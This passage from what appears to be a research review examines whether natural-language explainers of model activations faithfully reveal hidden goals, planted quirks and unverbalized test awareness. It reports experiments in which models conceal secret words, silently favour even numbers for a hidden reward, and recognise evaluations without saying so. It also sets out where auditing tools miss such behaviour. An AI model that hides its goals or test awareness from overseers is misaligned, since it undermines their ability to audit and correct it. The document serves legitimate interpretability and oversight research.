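The Taboo words were easiest to recover from tokens that come before the user's message. At those positions, the model has processed only the standard opening of a conversation, which gives it no reason to use its secret. Blasi Núñez and colleagues regard this as convenient for auditors, who don't need to find the right prompt. But it also suggests that the NLAs were detecting a permanent effect of the training rather than a secret that the model was using at the time.

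The main objection to evidence from implants is that an explainer that does well on them could still miss a goal that emerged gradually in ordinary training. To create an implant, researchers usually train a finished model intensively on a narrow set of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues found that this kind of training shifts the activations even on unrelated text. Amplifying the average shift was often enough to make a model reveal what the training had been about. A goal that emerged gradually might not leave such a trace.

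Karvonen and colleagues knew of this problem. The Taboo and gender models they used were trained on data that was 90% ordinary chat, which should weaken the mark. They still describe their targets as narrower and simpler than models produced by realistic training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection by putting each of three quirks into small models in seven different ways. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. For each quirk, the researchers adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often. If explainers responded only to how strongly a model shows a quirk, the scores for models with the same quirk should have been similar.

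The researchers gave activation oracles the differences in activations between altered and original models on unrelated prompts, and another language model guessed the quirk from the oracles' answers. The guesses were right 41.1% of the time for models that had learned the quirk directly. Accuracy was 16.3% for fresh models trained only on the replies of an altered model from a different family, although these models showed the quirk about as often as their teachers did. It was 10.8% for models that had picked up the quirk from examples mixed into a normal stage of their training, which is the more realistic case.

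Diluting the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. This makes Karvonen and colleagues' precaution less reassuring but doesn't refute it, because the Taboo models had far more ordinary text in their training mixture.

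The oracles may have read the activations accurately even where they scored low. A model that brings up submarines only in military conversations doesn't need to represent them while writing a bedtime story. If the quirk left no trace in those activations, an oracle was right not to mention it. The high scores are suspicious because the oracles found a quirk in places where the model had no use for it.

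Szablewski and colleagues also found that the best results generally depended on comparison with the original model. If a model acquired a goal during its main training, there may be no suitable earlier version to subtract. Their models had only about a billion parameters, and the planted quirks were harmless, so the size of the effect in large models with serious hidden goals is unknown.

Unusually clear traces can inflate the success rates on Taboo and similar tests, but they don't explain the failures. An oracle that names the wrong word when a model's secret is easy to read is unlikely to do better with one that is harder to read. Bazzani and Mossing's tests of hints and fabrications avoid the problem because nobody trained those mistakes into the model.

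## Do explanations predict what happens when something is changed?

An explanation of a model's behaviour implies what the model would do if something were different. For example, if a model misreads a piece of code because of the names in it, changing the names should prevent the mistake. Researchers can test such predictions by changing the explanation, the model's internal state or the prompt, without first planting a secret in the model.

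| What researchers change | What should follow if the explanation is faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation, and then the activation to match | The model behaves as the new wording implies. | A planned "rabbit" becomes a "mouse". |
| The model's internal state | The explanation changes in the same direction. | Pushing a model towards suspecting a test produces more mentions of tests. |
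| The prompt | The explanation helps someone predict whether the behaviour will change. | New variable names remove a coding error. |

### An early warning from neuron explanations

Researchers saw the need for such tests before trained explainers existed. In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of what activates each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 then scored each description by using it to predict the neuron's activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 descriptions with very high scores.

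On average, the neurons responded to only 64% of the examples their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered half of the examples the neurons responded to. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". The scores were high despite such errors because each was based on just ten text excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to the year 2000 but its description also includes 2001, the few random excerpts will rarely contain 2001 and expose the mistake.

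Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. Suppose a model is completing "The year after 2023 is", and researchers replace the activity of its supposed year neurons with the activity those neurons have when the prompt says 2000 instead. If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most of the tasks in the study, such as changing the tense of a verb, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so selecting neurons by description had missed ones that the model uses for these tasks.

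A description of what activates a neuron may be correct but useless for predicting what happens when someone changes that neuron, because the model may not use the concept there. Similarly, an explainer's account of an activation may be accurate but fail to predict how the target model behaves when someone changes that activation.

### Turning the rabbit into a mouse

With an NLA, researchers can edit the explanation itself and convert the edit into a change in the activation. In the couplet experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the explanation at the line break after "grab it" and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor R turned both the original explanation z and the edited one into activations. The researchers then added the difference to Claude's real activation h:

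$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number α sets the strength of the added change. At α = 0.5, the change is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". In one case, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers made the change only at the line break, so something at that position evidently affects a word Claude writes several words later.

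Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so even the successful edits broke the rhyme. If the edit had given Claude a new plan for a rhyme, we would expect the line to rhyme. A simpler explanation is that the edited text contains "mouse" and "house", and the edit made those words more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible and that the edit did not produce a fully coherent alternative plan.

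The subtraction also limits what the experiment can support, because whatever is the same in both versions of the explanation largely cancels out, including the invented quotation about a white jacket. A successful edit is therefore evidence about the words that changed, but the rest of the explanation may still be confabulated.

A more demanding test replaces the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The test may have failed on Opus because the plan mattered most at a different layer, because it was spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction was too poor.

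### A close copy can behave differently

The failure on Opus raises the question of whether an activation that looks right also has the right effects. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a small network that edits a model's activations, rather than with an NLA. The model reads a story about a moral dilemma and judges whether its author is in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user suggests that the author is. The small network has to edit the activations from one version so that the model behaves as though it had received the other.

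The researchers trained the network in two ways. One version learned to match the activations that the other prompt would have produced. The other learned to match the resulting probabilities for each next token, while the text of the response stayed fixed. They measured success by how much of the original difference in those probabilities the edit removed:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{remaining difference after the edit}}{\text{difference with no edit}}$$

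The network trained on activations matched them more closely than the network trained on the output, but it reproduced the behaviour less well. On an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, its recovery was 20.4%, compared with 47.8% for the other network. On a small Gemma model, matching activations could even give a negative recovery, meaning the output ended up further from the goal than if the researchers had left the model alone.

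A reconstruction can be close to the original activation and still change the model's output, because later layers don't use every part of the activation equally. A small error in a part they use heavily can matter more than a large error in a part they don't use. NLA training rewards closeness, so its reconstructions could have this weakness, although the size of the problem may differ when the activation has to pass through text. To measure it, researchers could replace the original activation with the reconstruction and compare the next-token probabilities.

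### Turning a reward into a penalty

The rhyme experiment doesn't show whether the edit changed a plan or only made a particular word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed another experiment in which the desired output isn't among the edited words. A user asks Claude for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contains a line of code that gives a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. Claude always gives an odd number when that line is absent, but almost always gives an even one, such as 42, when it is present, and never mentions the reward.

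According to the NLA explanations, even numbers earn a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, so an edited one might read that even numbers are penalized. They converted the edit into a direction, averaged it over five explanations of the same token, and added the average at that token, which was the closing bracket of the reward code. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction, and it still always answered with a number.

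This is stronger evidence than the couplet because making the word "penalty" more likely wouldn't by itself make an odd number more likely. Claude has to combine the changed information with the rule about even numbers. The researchers conclude that the explanation described a belief Claude held before it chose a number.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice but do not accept that it must be a belief. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so Claude may respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The original activation could hold a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and the edit might affect all of these in the same way.

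A simpler possible explanation is that the edit only weakened the reward information, which would help Claude return to its normal behaviour because the user had asked for an odd number. The random direction partly controls for this, but a random change is unlikely to affect that information as precisely as an edit about rewards. A more convincing test would reverse the task, with a user who wants an even number and a prompt that penalizes even numbers. If changing "penalty" to "reward" then produced more even numbers, and an edit that only removed the word "penalty" had less effect, the edit's meaning would explain the change.

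Changing the size of the reward or small details of the prompt can greatly alter how often Claude chooses an even number. The researchers also report that the experiment does not seem to work on the public version of the model.

### Does the explanation need to be true for the edit to work?

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested explanation edits with more controls, using an NLA for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. When reasoning about a mathematics problem, the model often stops to check its work and begins a new paragraph with "Wait" or a similar word. The last paragraph of each NLA explanation usually predicts the coming text. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a fixed sentence predicting either that the model would continue its derivation or that it would doubt itself. He then added the resulting direction once, at a paragraph break, and counted how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

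| Direction added at the break | Doubt at breaks before an ordinary paragraph | Doubt at breaks before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| From the "doubt" edit | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| From the "continue" edit | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The effects matched the meaning of the edits. The "doubt" edit made doubt about four times as common where it was rare, and the "continue" edit reduced it where it was almost certain. The random direction did neither. Vitenko kept the added direction to a quarter of the activation's length because at greater strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

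The wording predicted the effect less reliably when Vitenko averaged the edits over 35 paragraph breaks in one solution and reused the average on other problems. The averaged "continue" direction shortened answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. The averaged "doubt" direction did not reliably add doubt at any strength, although reversing the "continue" direction did. All 35 breaks came just before the model doubted itself, so there may have been little doubt left to add.

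These edits worked even though the NLA often described the model's reasoning poorly. Its FVE was 0.63 on web pages and chats but only 0.30 on reasoning. One explanation was right that the model had found a contradiction, but it quoted a sentence that was not in the solution. Vitenko did not test whether the NLA's explanations were necessary, and suggests that the reconstructor might produce a similar direction from two hand-written texts.

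Suppose a researcher wrote a sentence about a rabbit by hand, changed the rabbit to a mouse, and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a direction. If this altered the couplet as often as editing the verbalizer's explanation did, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn words into effective directions, but not that the verbalizer had read "rabbit" from the activation. The verbalizer could have recovered "carrot" and "grab it" and added "rabbit" itself, since it is a copy of the model that was about to write that word. An edit therefore supports an explanation best when hand-written alternatives don't have the same effect.

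### Moving a suspicion that nobody can see

Testing whether explanations respond to the model's state avoids this problem because the researchers don't alter the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model's own statements are an unreliable measure of this awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests much more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards (45.5% versus 12.5%), but mentioned being tested without prompting less often (2.3% versus 11.0%).

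Fraser-Taliente and colleagues again had a language model check 50 NLA explanations per transcript, this time for direct references to a test or benchmark, such as "this is a safety evaluation context". They counted a transcript as aware if the model flagged at least one explanation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

Nobody can observe whether Claude suspects a test, so the researchers changed things that should strengthen or weaken a suspicion. The NLA readings were generally higher on tests than in ordinary use. They exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never stated any suspicion.

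The researchers also changed Claude's internal state directly. They subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing, and added the difference at every layer. Adding it raised the NLA readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several changes were small enough to be noise.

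The agreement between these methods is good evidence that the NLA readings track something related to tests. Šekrst and Geld object that the readings need not track a belief that the model is being tested. Activations might represent that a prompt is artificial or looks like a benchmark question, and the explainer might add that the model thinks it is being tested. More realistic prompts would reduce these signals, just as they would reduce a belief about being tested.

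Steering partly answers this objection because the prompt stays the same. But when researchers add a direction derived from a statement about testing, the NLA may mention tests simply because they put the subject into the activation. The reductions are more informative because they show that the NLA's original mentions of tests depended on something related to testing in the activations, not only on the verbalizer's habits. They still don't show whether the activations encoded a belief that "this is a test" or a weaker association with tests.

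Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the percentages are useful for comparing conditions but don't measure how strongly Claude suspects a test. Under the 50-token rule, flagging only about one explanation in a thousand is enough to flag 5% of transcripts, if errors are independent. The researchers chose 5% because the NLA had flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, or 4%. With so few transcripts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so a reading just above 5% might be no higher than the rate for ordinary transcripts.

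In the blackmail test, Claude stated its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected it. This is partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. But even explanations of tokens next to the remark did not mention a test. So if NLA explanations don't mention a suspicion, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

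*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* offers a way to label each prompt. The researchers trained a Qwen model to put § in its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Linear probes, activation oracles and a method that translates activations into likely words all failed to reliably predict the symbol from earlier activations. The study did not test NLAs. The label is also imperfect, because the model used the symbol on almost every question from one multiple-choice exam but hardly ever on a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents. The symbol may therefore be a better sign of exam questions than of the kind of suspicion that matters in the blackmail test.

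### Predicting the effect of a new prompt

The most practical use of an explanation is to predict behaviour in a new situation. Researchers call an explanation counterfactually simulatable if it makes such predictions possible. *Would this change your answer?* uses a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to test explainers in this way on behaviour that arose without special training.

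CHIVE first collects 30 responses from a target model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real users. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways to find the cause, collecting another 30 responses each time. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the conclusion.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing this function:

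```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Calling the function with 10 and 2 gives a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9. The parameter names "max" and "min" suggest a different range from the one the arithmetic produces. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in one of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

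The researchers turn such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they discard the cases in between. Even the false claims are plausible, because the investigator had considered each edit promising enough to try. Further checks remove vague causes, results that don't repeat and edits that changed more than one thing, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma.

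Another language model, the predictor, then reads the original transcript and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In some runs, it can also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. It can't edit the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives three predictors' AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

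| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers allowed more calls or more tokens per call. They also had Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts and settings overnight, but this didn't help.

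The tools influenced the predictions. The NLA changed Claude's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards the view that the edit wouldn't matter. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The NLA sometimes helped. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, as a trick to prevent compiler optimizations. Claude at first thought the surrounding decompiler output had caused the mistake. The NLA explanations repeatedly mentioned compiler optimizations but never decompilers, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association. Claude changed its prediction, and the experiment confirmed that Gemma made the same mistake when it saw the code alone.

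### Why didn't the explanations help?

Confabulation is one possible reason. In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped this behaviour. The NLA explanations described Gemma as listing famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that the setting didn't matter. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the activation may well have contained that association, so the explanations could have been accurate and still have pointed to the wrong cause.

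Confabulation alone also can't easily explain the whole result, because the sparse autoencoder didn't help either. Its descriptions are labels written in advance, which leaves less room for inventing a story about a particular transcript. The labels can still be wrong, as the neuron descriptions in GPT-2 XL were.

A different reading is that the explanations lacked information about causes. The NLA text that the predictor had requested stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims about Gemma (0.6%). The figure rose to just 1.2% when the researchers searched the explanations of every token, so a poor choice of tokens was not the main problem. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

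Such information may be missing from an activation because the activation results from processing one prompt, whereas the response to a different prompt also depends on how the model's weights would process the change. For example, at the word "Crew" in a headline about a television star's generosity, an activation might represent a group of people without representing that "Fans" would have led Gemma to write a different story. Bazzani and Mossing suspected the same of their test with misleading hints. Alternatively, the activation might contain the information, but explainers might not report it because their current training doesn't reward doing so. Training explainers on the outcomes of CHIVE experiments would help distinguish these possibilities.

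The test may also fail to measure what explainers do well. CHIVE selects behaviour with a concrete cause in the prompt, which a predictor can find by reading the transcript. Explainers have helped in audits of altered models, where the task is often to find a secret that appears nowhere in the prompt. CHIVE also excludes explanations that refer to training data, so the NLA could not have scored for the clue that led researchers to the faulty translations behind Claude's Russian replies. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader of activations would do, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

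The CHIVE researchers accept that their test is only a proxy, but they question how much the NLA was needed even in its best-known successes. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four odd behaviours from the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the Russian replies, without mentioning the causes. For every behaviour, each model included the cause suggested by the NLA among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. A language model could therefore have proposed the same causes from the descriptions alone, though the researchers would have had no way to establish from its guesses which one was right. In the Russian case, the NLA explanations repeatedly mentioned the language, which gave the researchers a reason to pursue one of the guesses.

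## What reduces confabulation, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried to reduce confabulation at every stage, from how people use an explainer's answers back to how the target model is trained. Most of these remedies help, but all have drawbacks. Some discard correct answers along with false ones, some make explanations vaguer, and one works only for content that developers choose in advance.

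### Keeping only the answers that repeat

The easiest remedy doesn't change the explainer. An auditor asks an activation oracle the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and keeps an answer only if most of the samples agree. Bauer and colleagues tried this on Taboo models, taking ten samples per question and requiring 80% agreement. The filter raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer.

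Out of 1,000 questions, the filter leaves 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, down from about 466 and 534. It removes nearly all the errors, but also about 280 correct answers. A lower threshold would keep more correct answers and more errors.

Agreement works because an invention tends to change from one sample to the next. If the oracle gives a particular answer with probability p each time, the chance that at least eight of ten samples contain it is

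$$P(\text{keep}) = \sum_{j=8}^{10} \binom{10}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{10-j}$$

An oracle that picks a word at random from 20 candidates has a p of 0.05, and its answer has almost no chance of surviving. That chance rises to about 5% at a p of 0.5 and to 93% at a p of 0.9.

But the formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. An oracle that guesses nationality from a name might answer "Pakistan" in nine of ten samples about a man the target model represents as French, and the filter would usually keep the error. Taking more samples would make this worse, since with 100 the wrong answer would almost certainly pass. Checking whether a claim recurs across tokens has the same weakness.

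*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* shows that an oracle's error rate can differ greatly between hidden words. With an oracle for Gemma-2-9B, the most common of 20 sampled answers was right 63% of the time for the model hiding "jump", but never in 300 attempts for the models hiding "wave" and "song". For an auditor examining the "wave" model, every answer that passed the filter would be wrong, however good the average over all 20 words. With a sampling method that strongly favours an oracle's most likely answer, all ten runs ended on the same answer, whether it was right or wrong.

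### Can an oracle tell when it is right?

The same study compared five ways of scoring confidence in an oracle's answers, using four oracles from the Qwen and Gemma families and 6,000 answers for each method and oracle. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

| Source of the confidence | AUC across the four oracles |
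|---|---|
| Probability of each word on a list of 20 candidates | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer the oracle wrote | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked how confident it is | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 |

Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number didn't help. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Another oracle gave 100% for both a right and a wrong answer about a model hiding the word "blue", although its sampled answers agreed 75% of the time when it was right and 10% when it was wrong. The oracle's probabilities therefore contain a signal about its errors that is missing from its stated confidence.

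Scoring a list of candidates worked best, and it also raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. When the oracle answers in free text, generic words such as "secret" and "password" take probability away from the right answer. Even when none of the 20 sampled answers named the hidden word, the list method found it about a quarter of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The oracle therefore gave some wrong answers despite having useful information.

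However, the auditor needs the list, and someone looking for an unknown goal doesn't have one, as the study acknowledges. The method also always returns a candidate, so it would name a secret word even for a model that has none. All the models in the study had a secret word from the list, so nobody knows whether the method's confidence would be suitably low for an ordinary model.

Agreement among an oracle's answers also doesn't give the probability that an answer is correct until someone tunes the sampling temperature. At a low temperature, an oracle usually gives the same answer each time, and agreement differed from accuracy by 33 to 61 percentage points on average. The best temperature varied from 1.0 to 2.0 between oracles, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a reasonable temperature. With more known cases, rescaling the oracle's probability for its answer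 worked about as well as agreement and needed one answer instead of twenty.

Corrections learned from known cases may not transfer to new ones. For the Qwen3-8B oracle, the researchers used ten secret words to fit a standard rescaling of the agreement scores, then applied it to the other ten. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 9 points with the rescaling and 6 points without it. An auditor's unknown secret may differ from the known ones by much more than one common noun differs from another.

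### Asking questions that activations can answer

Filtering can't add information that an oracle never learned to report. Bauer and colleagues therefore replaced the LatentQA questions, many of which they thought couldn't be answered from the activations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of thought, which is the reasoning the target model writes before its answer. Claude had to split the text in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that part.

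These answers are better grounded than the old ones because they concern what the target model went on to write. But Sonnet had no access to the activations, so its judgment of which questions are "plausibly answerable" is still a guess. The target model's next step may not yet be determined when the first part ends, and training an oracle to name that step would then still teach it to guess.

Bauer and colleagues built AObench to measure the effect. It is a set of tests for oracles that covers hidden words, flattery, and why a model is about to revise its reasoning. It is designed to limit how much an oracle can gain by text inversion, and it also scores answers for vagueness and invented detail. On a scale where chance is zero, replacing the questions raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. The full recipe reached 0.435. Along with the new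 questions, it gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, used the target model's own writing in the token-prediction exercises, and doubled the strength at which the activations enter the oracle.

The score for avoiding invented detail first fell as answers became more specific. Later changes raised it from 68.8% to 84.6%, and answers also became less vague. Doubling the strength of the activations accounted for a rise from 79% to 85%, though it hardly affected the overall score. Perhaps the oracle relies more on its general knowledge when the activations are weak.

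Training on several layers takes longer, but this drawback is modest. These figures depend on a language model's judgement of open-ended answers, and Bauer and colleagues describe that judgement as noisy. They still find that their oracles hallucinate frequently.

### Writing out the text before answering

An oracle reads an activation and answers a question in a single step, so nobody can trace where each part of a wrong answer came from. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* introduces a method called AVPO that splits this process into two steps. One model, the inverter, tries to reconstruct the source text from a single activation without seeing the question. A second model then answers the question using only the inverter's text.

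The inverter first learns to reproduce short texts. The researchers then sample eight attempts per activation, score them, and train the inverter to prefer better attempts to worse ones. The score is

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

G measures whether the second model can answer a question about the general meaning, and D measures whether it can answer one about a detail. A measures how well the names and numbers match those in the source.

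With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and inverter, four rounds of this training gave scores of 59 out of 100 for general meaning and 62 for detail. The best earlier method scored 45 and 53.

The clearest reduction in confabulation appeared in a test on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text the inverter hadn't trained on. When asked for the patient's name, the earlier methods invented one 87% to 99% of the time, while AVPO did so 10% of the time. AVPO rarely got the name right either (3%, versus 1% to 9% for the others), so it mostly replaced false names with missing ones. This is still an improvement for an auditor, because a missing name doesn't mislead anyone.

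The rate of invented names was only 6% before the preference training began, so that training wasn't responsible for this. The second model never invented a name when the researchers gave it no text, so the most likely reason is that it can decline to answer when the recovered text contains no name, whereas the oracles had learned to answer every question.

Preference training also raised the share of the inverter's outputs that consisted largely of repeated phrases from under 1% to 28%. Accuracy on a patient's age fell from 49% to 27%, and accuracy on sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same score the second model got with no text.

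### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing tackled false claims in NLAs more directly by paying for true ones. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sees the source text, four sampled continuations of it, and a group of explanations. It gives each explanation a score s from 1 to 9, and the verbalizer's reward becomes

$$r = r_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

β was set so that the judge accounted for roughly half of the variation in the reward. Specific, correct claims score highly, errors are heavily penalized, and vague statements earn almost no credit.

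Penalizing false claims throughout training reduced them, but mostly by making the explanations less specific. The standard NLA described a set of album tags as coming from a "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC". The NLA trained with the penalty described the same text as a "Music listing involving release or artist context with informal update elements", which isn't false but would also fit many other texts.

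Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained an NLA normally for 500 updates and then applied the judge's reward for only 50 more. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, while a vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. However, the NLA became worse at naming concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. These concepts appear in the activations but not in the source text, so a judge that checks claims against the text may well discourage the NLA from mentioning them, which would suppress some of the reports that an auditor most wants.

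### A reward that sees more than the average

Lek and colleagues change what reconstruction rewards. In a standard NLA, the reconstructor makes one guess, u, at the activation h. When both have length 1, the squared error is

$$\lVert h-u\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2 - 2\,h\cdot u = 2 - 2\,h\cdot u$$

An explanation z usually fits many activations. Averaging the error over all of them replaces h with their mean, μ(z):

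$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-u\rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\mu(z)\cdot u$$

The formula depends on those activations only through their mean, μ(z). The best guess points in the direction of μ(z) and has an expected error of 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖. Two explanations with the same mean therefore have the same best possible score, even if one rules out many more activations.

This is why the word "horizontal" added nothing to the reward in the earlier example, where the activation was equally likely to point up, down, left or right.

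Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation, and asks it to remove the noise:

$$x = a\,h + b\,\epsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of the copy is signal and how much is noise. In a made-up example, the activation points right, at (1, 0), a is 0.6, b is 0.8, and the noisy copy lands at (0.5, 0.5), equally close to right and up. Without the explanation, the best estimate is about (0.22, 0.22), with a squared error of 0.66. The word "horizontal" rules out up and down, which moves the best estimate to (0.44, 0) and cuts the error to 0.32, so the explanation now earns a reward.

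The full reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\rVert^2 \, d\lambda$$

The symbol λ stands for the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, a²/b², and ε̂ for the reconstructor's estimate of the noise.

Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three models and used the same judges to compare them. Each cell lists the standard NLA's result first and Flow-NLA's second.

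| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Tokens in those claims | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 68.3% → 54.7% | 97.6% → 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 44.2% → 33.8% | 96.2% → 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 41.5% → 38.9% | 96.0% → 95.4% |

These are useful gains, but between 61% and 73% of the claims still fail. Under Flow-NLA, the false-claim rate stayed close to or below its level after the warm start, and writing defects per explanation grew by 0.23 to 0.32, roughly a third as much as with the standard reward. So the new reward mainly prevents further training from making the explanations worse, and most of the confabulation learned in the warm start remains.

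The reason for the improvement is uncertain. Flow-NLA rewards any words that help remove the noise, which can include a false name. Lek and colleagues also caution that they cannot credit the new reward alone, because the runs differed in other ways. The method is also harder to train. An earlier version of the reward failed because the reconstructor's samples became less varied than real activations.

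### Passing the activation through a list of concepts

A different approach limits what the explainer receives. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a narrow channel between the activation and the model that answers questions. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 that match most strongly:

$$h' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b)$$

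The matrix W_enc measures the matches, TopK sets all but the 16 largest to zero, and W_emb turns those back into a list of numbers, h′. A second model, the decoder, answers questions from h′ without the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select matches to fit an answer the question suggests. The encoder and decoder first train together on predicting the next 16 tokens of web pages, and the decoder then trains on questions about what the target model assumes about its users.

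The main benefit is that a reader can look up which concepts were active when the decoder made a surprising claim. Llama 3.1 8B refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description mentioning legal or formal contexts.

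This is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems. The question included self-interest as a possible answer. The concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events, and the researchers don't report how often it is active on harmless requests. A request to rob a bank may activate concepts related to the law even if fear of liability isn't why the model refuses.

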